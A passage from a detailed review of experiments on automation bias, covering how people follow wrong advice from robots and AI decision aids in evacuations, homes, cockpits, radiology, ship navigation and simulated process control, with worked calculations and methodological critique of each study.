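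Nayyar and Wagner planned three variations that would come closer to testing a wrong instruction. The robot would change its directions partway through the evacuation, people working for the experimenters would ignore the robot, or the robot would tell the participant to stay in the building while the alarm sounded. Participants would have a reason to doubt the robot in the third variation because most people have learned to leave when they hear a smoke alarm, although staying can be correct in some emergencies.

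### Odd requests in someone else's home

The fire experiments put people under pressure and gave them a robot labelled as a specialist. *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) tested people without an emergency. The researchers asked 40 people aged 19 to 60 to imagine visiting a friend for lunch at a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. The friend was not home yet, so each participant dealt with the friend's robot assistant.

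For some participants the robot worked correctly. It did what they selected and moved smoothly to where it was going. For others it carried out a selection incorrectly and sometimes drove in the wrong direction. The robot then took all of them through four steps:

- It asked them to throw away a pile of unopened letters.
- It asked them to pour orange juice into a plant.
- It invited them to pick up the friend's laptop and look up a recipe.
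- It told them the password needed to log in to the friend's account.

People who had the faulty robot rated it as significantly less trustworthy, but they were about as willing to do what it asked. In a second paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), Salem and colleagues wrote that most participants in both conditions followed the unusual requests, even though those with the faulty robot recognised that it was faulty. Willingness to comply depended significantly on the type of request, for example on whether its effects could be undone, as they can when letters are put in a bin but not when juice is poured into soil.

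The robot's errors were not in the task on which people later had to rely on it. Driving the wrong way suggests poor navigation, but it is little evidence of whether a friend wants some letters thrown away. A participant could reasonably think less of the robot as a machine and still assume that it was passing on its owner's wishes. The faulty robot is therefore a weak test of whether people take a robot's reliability into account. The test with the robotic dog had a similar problem, because the dog searched for cubes and then advised on puzzles.

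Participants could see that the requests were strange without knowing the robot's record, because anyone knows that a guest should not throw out unopened post or log in to a friend's computer. In that respect they had better grounds for refusing than people in the mock fire did. But the requests were not demonstrably wrong. The letters might have been junk mail, and the robot had the password, which could suggest that the friend had approved its use. A person could obey all four steps because of a sensible but mistaken guess about what the friend wanted.

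Participants could also have obeyed because they knew nothing real was at stake, and eight of the 40 mentioned the experiment when they explained their decisions. Salem and colleagues suggested that observing people who did not know they were in an experiment could give important insights, but doubted they could get ethical approval to do this in people's homes.

In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) had a robot ask people to let it into a secure university dormitory. Wagner notes that residents had recently received security warnings and did not know the encounter was an experiment. Groups let the robot in on 10 of 14 occasions (71 per cent), more often than people on their own did. When the researchers disguised it as a delivery robot for a fictional company, Robot Grub, 16 of 21 individuals let it in (76 per cent).

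The request was faulty because it went against the building's security, and residents could know this without knowing anything about robots. Fifteen individuals and groups identified the robot as a possible bomb threat, and 13 of them still helped it in. The researchers learned of these suspicions in interviews afterwards, so some people may have thought of a bomb only in hindsight.

Opening a door for a robot is compliance, but it is only loosely related to automation bias. The robot asked for a favour, and many people hold a door open for a stranger too. It did not offer a judgement that residents could use in place of their own. The delivery disguise worked by giving them a believable reason to open the door. To find out how much being a robot contributed, the researchers would need a person to make the same request at the same door, with the same food and excuse.

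### Information and recommendations from a health robot

Most of these robots did little besides give instructions. In *I am Robot, Your Health Adviser for Older Adults*, Giorgi, Minutolo and colleagues (2023) varied how directive a small humanoid Nao robot was by having it describe a situation in one condition and recommend an action in another. The participants were 30 people aged 60 to 80.

The participants first ticked groups of symptoms they had experienced in the past week. An actor playing a pharmacy dispenser then gave each of them two coloured boxes representing food supplements, and told them to ask the robot, a "professional health adviser", about benefits, doses and diet. The robot answered questions about the two boxes for all 30 participants. For 15 of them, it then recommended a third supplement that the dispenser had not supplied.

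The robot's advice was never wrong, though it went beyond what the dispenser had advised. The robot took its answers from a closed set of facts based on guidance from Britain's National Health Service, and it chose the third supplement to match the symptoms the person reported. Participants had little way to judge the advice themselves, because the dispenser deliberately did not tell them what the supplements were or what they were for.

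No one acted on the advice either. The dispenser told participants not to swallow anything, and Giorgi and colleagues measured compliance with a questionnaire. The 15 people who had received a recommendation rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that they would have taken the supplement if it had been real, and on average they agreed moderately. These ratings measure a stated intention to follow good advice, so the study cannot provide a commission error rate.

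Trust in the robot's advice about supplements hardly changed, whether people received only information or also a recommendation, and the two groups did not differ reliably. Giorgi and colleagues had expected people to prefer plain information. Trust in a robot's advice on prescription medicines, which this robot had not discussed, fell from 4.47 to 3.53 in the information-only group (p = 0.033). It fell by 0.53 in the group that also received a recommendation, but that drop was not statistically significant.

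They interpreted this as a sign that recommendations protect trust, but a significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in the other do not show that the groups differ. The direct test found no significant difference between them (p = 0.499). The two falls were 0.93 and 0.53 points. With 15 people in each group, a gap of 0.4 points could easily arise by chance.

The same set-up could test wrong advice if the robot recommended a supplement for symptoms the person had not reported, in a version where each box is labelled with its use. People would then be able to notice the error, and the researchers could count how many put the box in their bag. As in this study, nobody would need to swallow anything.

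### Stating a condition or commanding an action

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied how pilots handle ice on an aircraft with help from a decision aid that was sometimes wrong. They compared status displays, which report a condition such as ice on the tail, with command displays, which tell the pilot what to do, such as which power or flap setting to use. They also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

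Accurate information from either kind of display helped pilots deal with the ice, but inaccurate information made them perform worse than in the baseline condition. The drop was particularly large with command displays and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

The advice here was faulty because its content did not match the state of the aircraft. Pilots' ability to recognise this depended partly on their experience. A pilot who recognises a type of icing has some idea of how the aircraft should behave and can notice that the display does not fit. Pilots have much less to compare the display with in an unfamiliar condition, which may be why wrong advice did more harm there.

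Commands could do more damage simply because they leave out the step of choosing a response, which a status display still requires:

share who act wrongly on a status display = share who believe it × share of believers who choose the matching response

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of 100 pilots believe a wrong display, whether it is a command or a status display. With the command display, all 70 take the wrong action. With the status display, pilots must choose the response themselves, and if 80 per cent of the 70 choose the one that matches the display, 56 take the wrong action. The command display therefore produces 14 more errors, although pilots believed both displays equally often. With the same numbers and a correct display, the command leads 14 more pilots to take the right action.

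A command can also make an error harder to notice. A pilot told that there is "ice on the tail" can compare that with how the aircraft is handling, but a pilot told to change the flaps has to work out what the aid has assumed before checking whether it is true. To test whether commands hide errors or only skip a step, a researcher could ask pilots after each trial what condition they thought the aircraft was in. If commands only skip a step, pilots should be misled about the ice equally often with both displays. If commands hide the error, fewer pilots should realise that the aid has misjudged the ice when they use the command display.

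The augmented-reality search study by Warden and colleagues fits the finding about commands. Students followed an arrow far more than a picture of the target, although only the arrow pointed to the wrong object.

Reporting a condition without recommending an action does not always protect people from error, as the false fire message in the early flight simulator experiments showed. If a report has one obvious response, people choose it almost automatically, and a status display may work much like a command. Status displays should have the greatest advantage over commands when a condition has several possible responses, or when the person can easily check the report.

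The robots in the mock fire and the Hertfordshire house gave only directives during the critical part of the experiment, so we can't tell from the results how much of the obedience came from the directive form. An evacuation experiment could test this by presenting the same false content in two ways. In virtual evacuations, Wagner's group had a robot display messages such as "The other exit is blocked." If that exit were open and people could see the door from where they stood, the message would be false information they could check. For a second group, the robot would only point the other way. A third group would evacuate without a robot, to show how many people would have avoided that exit anyway.

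## How much does wrong advice damage performance?

In experiments that also measured performance without the aid, wrong advice has lowered accuracy by between zero and about 40 percentage points. Even an aid that lowers accuracy by 40 points when it is wrong can improve a person's average performance if it is usually right.

Unlike compliance rates, outcome measures record how the task turned out, such as how many answers were right, how far apart two ships passed, how long a scan took to read or how much money a player earned. The damage is the difference between two outcomes on the same items:

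damage = performance without advice − performance with wrong advice

### How a good average can hide the damage

Suppose people answer 70 per cent of two-choice questions correctly on their own. They then get an aid that is right 90 per cent of the time. They follow its advice 95 per cent of the time when it is right and 60 per cent of the time when it is wrong. Anyone who rejects wrong advice must choose the right answer, so accuracy on those questions is 40 per cent. Overall accuracy is:

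(0.90 × 0.95) + (0.10 × 0.40) = 0.895, or 89.5 per cent

In 1,000 questions, this works out as follows:

| | Questions | Right without the aid | Right with the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid is right | 900 | 630 | 855 |
| Aid is wrong | 100 | 70 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 700 | 895 |

The aid prevents 225 errors and causes 30, so average accuracy rises by 19.5 points. The average alone doesn't show that accuracy falls by 30 points on the questions where the aid is wrong. A person who followed every recommendation would have a slightly higher average, at 90 per cent, but would get all 100 of the wrong-advice questions wrong.

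The average also counts all errors equally. The 30 new errors would do more harm overall than the 225 errors prevented if each new error were more than 7.5 times as harmful as each prevented one. This could happen if the aid prevented needless follow-up scans but caused missed cancers.

The table assumes that the 100 questions the aid gets wrong are no harder than the rest. If people would get only half of those 100 right without the aid, the damage is 10 points rather than 30.

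### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook and colleagues measured the damage against each person's own first answer. Their participants played the operator of an armed drone that visited 12 places. At each place, they saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with one for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

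After the participant answered, a robot agreed or disagreed. The participant answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed half the time, regardless of who was right. It had told participants it could make mistakes, and they didn't find out during the task whether any answer was correct. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike.

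| | In the laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | 18.3 | 23.7 |

Participants also went against their own first identification when deciding whether to fire, in 61.9 per cent of disagreements in the laboratory and 66.7 per cent online.

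Accuracy could fall below 50 per cent because a robot that disagrees at random is usually wrong when it disagrees with someone who is usually right. In the laboratory, 72 of every 100 disagreements would have contradicted a right answer. The published figures imply that participants switched from right to wrong in about 38 of those 72 cases and from wrong to right in about 20 of the other 28, a net loss of 18 right answers. They therefore abandoned about 53 per cent of their right answers when the robot disagreed, slightly lower than the overall reversal rate.

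For the online experiment, the same calculation implies that people reversed 70 per cent of their right answers and 62 per cent of their wrong ones. But in Holbrook and colleagues' statistical model, people were less likely to reverse an answer if it was right. If the model and the reversal rate are both correct, accuracy fell by at most about 20 points. The damage is still large, but the figure of 23.7 points may overstate it.

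These falls apply only to the half of the trials on which the robot disagreed. When it agreed, participants kept their answer at least about 98 per cent of the time, so accuracy hardly changed. Across all trials, accuracy fell by roughly 9 points in the laboratory and 12 online. The high rate of unchanged answers also suggests that being asked twice caused few reversals by itself, although no group answered twice without hearing from the robot.

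Participants who reversed an answer had been less sure of it than those who kept theirs. In the laboratory, their initial confidence averaged 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer. Participants were also less willing to reverse an answer of "civilians" than one of "enemies". The accuracy figure does not reflect this difference, because it gives sparing an enemy the same weight as killing a civilian.

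Holbrook's laboratory has since moved on to virtual-reality fires and shootings, where wrong advice can delay people as well as lead them to a wrong answer. UC Merced, Holbrook's university, describes one study in which more than half of the participants delayed leaving because a robot told them to stay. Nayyar and Wagner had planned a similar evacuation test. Counting the people who waited shows how many complied, but measuring the damage would require comparing how long people took to leave with and without the robot.

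### Errors that outlasted the aid

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), Vicente and Matute used a stronger baseline: a separate group that did the same task without advice. Participants looked at images of tissue made up of dark and light cells, and diagnosed a fictitious disease by judging which colour was more common. Some also saw an AI system's diagnosis above each image. In the first experiment, the AI was right on 50 of the 60 images. It was wrong on all ten images with one particular 40/60 split of colours, which were harder than most but still easy to judge by eye.

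On those ten images, the 85 students with the AI made an average of 2.21 errors and the 84 without it made 0.69, so having the AI raised the error rate by about 15 percentage points. Errors varied widely among the students with the AI (the standard deviation was 3.17), with some making almost none and others making many.

Both groups got nearly all the other images right, so the AI had almost no errors to prevent. Unlike the aid in the worked example, it therefore lowered overall accuracy, from about 98 per cent without it to about 96 per cent with it. But that two-point difference is still a poor guide to accuracy on the ten images.

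The next two experiments tested whether people would keep making the errors without the AI. The table gives the share of errors on images with the problematic split.

| Experiment | Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Second | Alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Third | AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Third | Alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In the second experiment, removing the AI halved the error rate, but people still made errors more than three times as often as those who had never used it. In the third, removing it hardly lowered the rate. Participants who worked alone first made errors on 7 per cent of the images, then on 37 per cent once the AI began advising them, the same rate as people who had used it from the start.

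Vicente and Matute offered two explanations. People who had stopped examining the images may have needed time to start again, or they may have learned a false rule from the AI. Some evidence for the second comes from images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer and had never appeared with a label. In the second experiment, people who had used the AI classified an average of 2.91 of these five images in the direction of its earlier errors, compared with 2.15 for those who had not. Being slow to start checking again would not by itself push people towards one answer.

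In the third experiment, 81 per cent of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's recommendations, so noticing mistakes is evidently not enough to prevent the damage. A study that stops measuring when the aid is switched off will also miss part of the harm.

### Wrong suggestions in radiology

The 27 radiologists in the 2023 mammography experiment graded each image on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, reported how often the grades were correct when the supposed AI system was right and when it was wrong:

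| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The fall from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, often read as the damage done by wrong advice, also includes the benefit of right advice, because the higher figure is accuracy with right suggestions rather than with none. If inexperienced radiologists could grade 60 per cent of these mammograms correctly by themselves, right suggestions added about 20 points and wrong ones removed about 40. The mammograms with wrong suggestions were also different from those with right ones, and may have been harder to grade.

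The result is best treated as historical. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated, that its error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. It also describes a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden with nearly 106,000 women, in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44 per cent.

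The detection figures are averages, so they could fail to show losses on cancers that the AI missed. The trial also counted cancers found between screening rounds, which provides a partial check. These were no more common with AI support (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76 without it), so any cancers missed because of the AI were too few to raise the total noticeably.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025) includes a baseline without AI, which the 2023 mammography experiment lacked. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI, looking for aneurysms (weak, bulging arteries). When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 23 per cent of readings (7 of 30), compared with 63 per cent (19 of 30) when they read the same scans without AI.

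The drop was 13 points for moderately experienced readers and zero for very experienced readers. Judging by the number of readings, each group had only three readers, so one unusually trusting reader could account for much of the difference between groups.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study, published in July 2026, that found a different kind of damage, omission errors. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham asked ten readers to examine 60 mammography cases alone, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On cancers that the tool failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71 to 39 per cent.

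Readers did better with the tool on healthy cases that it wrongly marked as suspicious. They cleared 39 per cent of these cases with the tool, compared with 21 per cent alone. Each mark came with a score, and low scores may have reassured readers. On one normal mammogram, the tool marked three areas but scored them only 10 or 35 out of 100, and the number of readers who raised a false alarm fell from six to two.

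The readers could instead have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms because they had become less inclined to recall patients by the second session, whatever the tool marked. But they also looked slightly less closely at the missed cancers with the AI than without it, which fits the idea that the lack of a mark made them less watchful.

Chen's team also measured reading time. The median was 25 seconds for cases with no marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more. This is weak evidence that the marks caused the difference, because mammograms with many suspicious-looking areas probably take longer to read anyway. Comparing the same cases with and without marks would be a better test.

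The measured damage can also depend on which decision researchers score. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainee doctors graded breast images and recommended what to do for the patient. Wrong AI estimates significantly reduced the accuracy of the recommendations but not of the grades, so scoring only the grades would have missed most of the harm to patients' care. In 19 per cent of the cases that trainees graded correctly, they changed their recommendation to follow the wrong estimate.

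### Safety margins at sea

In a task with two possible answers, accuracy on wrong-advice trials gives the same information as the compliance rate. In other tasks, the outcome can be slightly worse or much worse. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, measured one such outcome in a simulated collision between two ships.

Students steered one ship while another approached. A decision aid called Caskade recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course, and the student then had eight seconds to choose a direction and a narrow or wide turn. In the second experiment, with 56 students, 24 of the 32 recommended turns were correct and eight were wrong. Students followed 75.3 per cent of the correct recommendations and 56.6 per cent of the wrong ones. In the first experiment, with 72 students and only four wrong recommendations, the figures were much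 closer, at 72 and 68 per cent.

The researchers also recorded the miss distance, the gap in pixels between the ships at their closest point. Two students might both follow a wrong recommendation to turn left, one with a wide turn that clears the other ship easily and one with a narrow turn that almost hits it. A compliance rate would count both turns as the same error, but the miss distance shows how dangerous each one was.

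The miss distances for the wrong recommendations in the second experiment are surprising:

| Wrong recommendation | Miss distance if followed | Miss distance if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 55.9 pixels | 20.7 pixels |
| Turn right | 58.2 pixels | 20.9 pixels |

Students who followed the wrong advice passed the other ship at nearly three times the distance of those who rejected it. Because a larger distance is safer, this result taken literally means that following the wrong advice made them safer.

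The way Pharmer and colleagues defined a wrong recommendation may be part of the explanation. The aid gave each direction three penalties of up to 1: for passing too close, for straying from the original course, and for breaking a rule that favours turning right. The direction with the lower total counted as correct. If a right turn has penalties of 0.5, 0.3 and 0 (total 0.8) and a left turn has penalties of 0.2, 0.4 and 1 (total 1.6), "turn left" is the wrong recommendation, even though it leaves more room between the ships.

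This cannot explain the second row. If the aid was wrong to recommend a right turn, the left turn must have had the lower total despite breaking the rule. Assuming breaking the rule carried the full penalty of 1, a shorter detour alone could not offset it, so the left turn must also have been safer. Students who rejected the advice should then have passed at a greater distance, but the table shows that they passed closer.

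The published table may contain a mistake, such as swapped labels. Its compliance rates, 45.9 per cent for left turns and 53.8 per cent for right turns, also cannot average to the 56.6 per cent given in the text, because both are lower. Alternatively, students may have mostly rejected the advice in the most difficult situations, where any turn would have left little room. Students chose whether to follow the advice, so the situations in the two columns are not comparable.

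In the first experiment, the average miss distance was 50.8 pixels when the aid was wrong and 54.5 when it was right, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither experiment had an unaided group, so neither can show how much the wrong advice reduced safety. Students in the second experiment did comply with wrong advice less often than with right advice.

### Fewer explosions and less money

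A robot can also change what people do even when it is unclear whether they perform better or worse. Gummerum, Hanoch and colleagues (2025), in *Robots to the Rescue*, tested this with 172 students using a common measure of risk-taking, the balloon analogue risk task. Each student inflated 30 balloons on a screen. Each pump added a penny to the balloon's value, which the student could collect at any time, but a burst balloon paid nothing. The total determined how many tickets the student received in a raffle for shopping vouchers.

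One group played alone. For the other two, a 1.2-metre humanoid robot called Pepper stood beside the desk and commented on their choices. It encouraged one group to take risks, asking questions such as "Why did you stop pumping?", and discouraged the other from taking them, for example by telling students they were risking too much.

The published estimates imply that students with the discouraging robot pumped about 37 per cent less, burst about 33 per cent fewer balloons and earned about 36 per cent less money than students who played alone. None of the three measures differed significantly between students with the encouraging robot and those who played alone.

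The discouraging robot therefore improved one outcome and worsened another. The rules of the game show why. Each balloon was equally likely to burst at any point up to 128 pumps, so a player who plans to stop after k pumps earns on average:

expected pennies = k × (128 − k) / 128

The average payout per balloon is highest at 64 pumps, where it is 32 pence and half the balloons burst. A player who stops at 40 pumps bursts 31 per cent of the balloons and averages 27.5 pence. Cutting back to 25 pumps reduces the bursts to 20 per cent and the average to about 20 pence, which is better for avoiding explosions but worse for winning vouchers.

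The comparison with students who played alone has a weakness because, despite random assignment, those students rated themselves more willing to take risks than both groups with a robot (4.07 on a scale from 0 to 7, against 3.52 for both). The difference in pumping remained when Gummerum and colleagues adjusted for this. The two groups with a robot had equal ratings, but students with the discouraging robot pumped about 13 fewer times per balloon than those with the encouraging one. The robot's presence alone cannot explain this difference, so its comments changed what people did.

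The experiment cannot produce a commission error rate. Nobody could know when a particular balloon would burst, so neither robot's advice about it was right or wrong. Students who usually stopped well short of 64 pumps would have earned more on average by continuing, so the robot that urged them to take more risks was not giving most cautious players bad financial advice.

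## Does following wrong advice show bias, trust or something else?

Following wrong advice does not by itself show bias or trust. The person may have made a sensible bet that the advice was right, looked at contrary evidence without taking it in, or obeyed because there seemed to be no alternative. To separate these explanations, researchers can work out when following the advice gives better expected results, record what people look at before they decide, and ask them why they complied.

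### When following is the better bet

Suppose a person answers two-choice questions correctly 70 per cent of the time, and a decision aid does so 90 per cent of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the aid is no more likely to fail on questions the person gets wrong. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The aid is right and the person wrong on 27 per cent of all questions (0.90 × 0.30), and the reverse is true on 7 per cent (0.10 × 0.70). Therefore:

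chance that the aid is right when they disagree = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) = 0.79, or 79 per cent

A person with nothing else to go on therefore does best by switching to the aid's answer whenever the two disagree, even though this produces a commission error rate of 100 per cent.

If the aid is right only half the time, only the aid is right in 15 per cent of cases (0.50 × 0.30) and only the person is right in 35 per cent (0.50 × 0.70). The aid is right in 30 per cent of disagreements, so the person should ignore it. With two options and independent errors, switching to the aid's answer makes a correct answer more likely whenever the aid is more accurate than the person.

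The assumption of independence matters less than the person's accuracy on the particular question. If the person and the 90 per cent aid never made the same mistake, the aid would be right in 75 per cent of disagreements. If the person also got wrong every question that the aid got wrong, the aid would be right in all of them. But someone who is right 70 per cent of the time overall may have a 95 per cent chance of being right on an easy question, and the aid would then be right in only 32 per cent of disagreements on such questions.

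For this reason, some of the difference in "automation bias" between West Point cadets and the public could be a difference in skill. Kahn and colleagues coded every switch to incorrect advice as automation bias, but the cadets had done much better than the public in the practice rounds (77 per cent correct, against 52 per cent). Suppose both groups believed the AI was right 60 per cent of the time. A typical member of the public should then expect the AI to be right in 58 per cent of disagreements, and a typical cadet in 31 per cent. Switching would be reasonable for the member of the public but a mistake for the cadet, although they have the same opinion of the AI.

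A person may also be able to check the advice before deciding. If a check always reveals the right answer, it is worth making when:

cost of checking < chance that the aid is wrong × cost of an error

When a user disagrees with the 90 per cent aid, the aid has a 21 per cent chance of being wrong. If an error would waste ten minutes, a check is worth making when it takes less than about two minutes.

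A commission error is evidence of bias only if the person could have checked the advice with reasonable effort or knew that the aid was poor. The students in Skitka's study could have checked, although the tracking task took some of their attention.

### Could people have known that the advice was poor?

People often have no way to find out how good an adviser is. In the four experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted to the quality of an AI adviser only when they were explicitly told the correct answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong on every previous question was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

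Participants found arguments for true answers more persuasive than arguments for false ones only if they could talk with the adviser and were already confident of the true answer. Those who lacked confidence, or who only read fixed hints, accepted false claims as readily as true ones. They had no knowledge of their own to test the claims against and no record of the adviser's mistakes.

The same problem affects the drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues, where participants had little chance to discover that the robot disagreed at random.

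A confident person might still judge an adviser by whether it contradicts something that seems obvious. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) looked for this in an experiment where people revised their probability estimates after seeing an AI's recommendation. The researchers identified rounds in which someone was at least 90 per cent sure, the AI disagreed, and the person barely changed their estimate. In the next round, people changed their estimates by 4.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.9 points at other times. But most of the identified rounds came from people who rarely changed their estimates anyway. After adjustment for this and other differences, the gap was only 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

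Some participants may also have had little reason to care whether the advice was right. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, to make judgements in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find automation bias used experts doing tasks from their own field. Three other studies with experts and realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias than the rest.

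The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's recommendations properly. This is plausible because such workers earn more by finishing quickly. But the experts also knew more about the task, so the comparison cannot separate motivation from skill. The survey's counts are also rough, since the groups it describes within the nine studies add up to ten.

Whether people act on a doubt also depends on how much effort it takes. In the large experiment cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, correcting a wrong suggestion took extra effort, so some participants may have noticed the error and left it alone.

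### Recording what people check

Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology measured checking directly, using a simulation called AutoCAMS. Participants oversee a spacecraft's life-support system, which controls oxygen, cabin pressure and other conditions. When a fault occurs, an automated aid raises an alarm and gives a diagnosis. Participants can send the repair order that matches the diagnosis or investigate first.

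The readings needed to test the diagnosis stay hidden until the participant clicks on a tank, flow meter or graph, and each then appears for ten seconds. The computer logs every click, so the researchers can calculate how thoroughly someone checked:

verification score = relevant readings opened before the repair order / all relevant readings

A score of 0 means that the person accepted the diagnosis without looking at any relevant reading, and 1 means a complete check. According to *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey introduced this approach in 2008, and 21 per cent of their participants accepted a wrong diagnosis.

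*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) found that a much higher rate of people followed wrong advice. The analysis covered 23 engineering students who dealt with 14 faults using a diagnostic aid. The aid diagnosed 11 faults correctly, failed to report two, and misdiagnosed the last. Seventy-four per cent of the students accepted the wrong diagnosis. About 80 per cent of them had not opened all the relevant readings, and the rest had.

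The aid diagnosed the first nine faults correctly. On those faults, students who later caught its wrong diagnosis opened 89 per cent of the relevant readings, while those who later accepted it opened 49 per cent. This is good evidence that a habit of skipping checks leads to commission errors. The difference in checking appeared before the aid had given any wrong advice, unlike in the genetic study by Parasuraman and colleagues.

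The experiment also casts doubt on the idea that general trust in the aid explains the errors. During training, half of the students had seen the aid fail to report two faults. These students later looked at more readings while no alarm was on, and only 18 per cent of them missed the first fault that the aid failed to report, compared with 80 per cent of the others. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly, and they accepted the wrong one about as often. A single level of trust cannot explain both results, because the students had learned to doubt that no alarm meant no fault but had not learned to doubt the diagnoses.

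### Looking without seeing

In their first experiment, Manzey and colleagues tested 56 engineering students, 42 with a diagnostic aid and 14 without. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then gave a wrong diagnosis. Eighteen of the 42 aided students (43 per cent) accepted it, while 13 of the 14 unaided students identified the same fault correctly. The unaided baseline was therefore at most 7 per cent. By the formula for separating followers from people who would have erred anyway, between 38 and 43 per cent of the aided students followed the aid.

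According to the click logs, 11 of the 18 people who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to reject it, and the other seven had checked incompletely. Accepting the wrong diagnosis was therefore not enough to show that someone had followed the aid without looking.

The logs also recorded how long each student spent per reading. Students who caught the error slowed down sharply when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who accepted the wrong diagnosis spent about as long as they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues inferred that these students had looked at the numbers without processing them, and called this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. They compared it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere.

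Timing alone cannot show whether slowing down helps students notice an error, because students may look for longer after they have noticed a contradiction. It also cannot show whether a student noticed the contradiction at all, because one who noticed it and quickly dismissed it would have the same short times as one who never noticed it.

The second experiment tested what information people had taken in. Eighty-eight students used the simulation. At the end of each session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as the student had accepted or rejected it. They asked the student which diagnosis the aid had given, which readings the student had opened, and how those readings related to each other. They then compared the answers with the click logs.

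Eleven students had accepted the wrong diagnosis, for three different reasons:

| What the log and the questions showed | Students |
|---|---|
| Had not opened all the necessary readings | 6 |
| Had opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed | 4 |
| Had opened them all, reported the contradiction and still followed the aid | 1 |

Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had already reported on the same 88 students in *Misuse of automation* (2010), so the two papers are not independent evidence.

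Three of the four students who could not report the readings correctly said that a nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower. The wrong diagnosis predicted a normal flow. These students might never have registered the number, or they might have read it correctly and then misremembered it in a way that fitted their decision. The researchers asked immediately, which makes the second explanation less likely but does not rule it out. The student who knew about the contradiction could not clearly explain the decision.

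Ignorance is unlikely to explain the errors. The students had practised for about four hours, and only those who passed a 45-minute test on the second day could continue. The readings also unambiguously contradicted the aid. The results are therefore strong evidence that people can open the right information and still make a commission error, but four cases are too few to estimate how often inattention is the cause.

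Saving time might explain some of the incomplete checks. In the first experiment, students with an aid took an average of 21 to 29 seconds after the alarm to send the correct repair order, and presumably spent much of that time checking. Suppose that after 18 correct diagnoses a student put the chance of a wrong one at 5 per cent, and that a wrong repair order would waste two minutes. A complete check would then save six seconds on average and could easily take longer. Skipping it would be efficient unless the student cared about protecting the imaginary crew's oxygen or wanted to follow the instruction to check. But saving time would not explain why the 11 students who opened every reading still followed the wrong advice, since they had already taken the time to check.

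### Evidence from eye tracking and trust ratings

Click logs work only when people have to open each piece of information. On an ordinary screen or a medical image, researchers need to track people's eyes, and there is still little eye-tracking evidence on wrong advice. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* recorded three radiologists reading chest X-rays with simulated computer-aided detection, which draws boxes around suspicious areas. The main analysis covered only correctly placed boxes, so it does not show where the radiologists looked when a box was wrong. Even a complete record would leave the problem that Manzey and colleagues found, because people can look at something without taking it in.

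*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) separates three outcomes that researchers can measure when AI advice is wrong: scepticism (doubting it), verification (checking it) and reliance (accepting it). The paper classifies several earlier studies as having measured only reliance, including one in which people solved mazes with an AI's help. A researcher who measures only reliance would miss the doubt of someone who questioned an answer, couldn't find a way to check it and accepted it anyway.

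Trust is also distinct from checking, though the two are related. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, participants who trusted the system more agreed with its advice more often (a correlation of 0.43) and used the underlying evidence less (−0.29). Trust accounted for only 18 per cent of the variation in agreement and 8 per cent of the variation in evidence use.

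Conversely, reading the evidence may also have determined how much some people trusted the AI. One participant described trusting it less when its decision contradicted the evidence.

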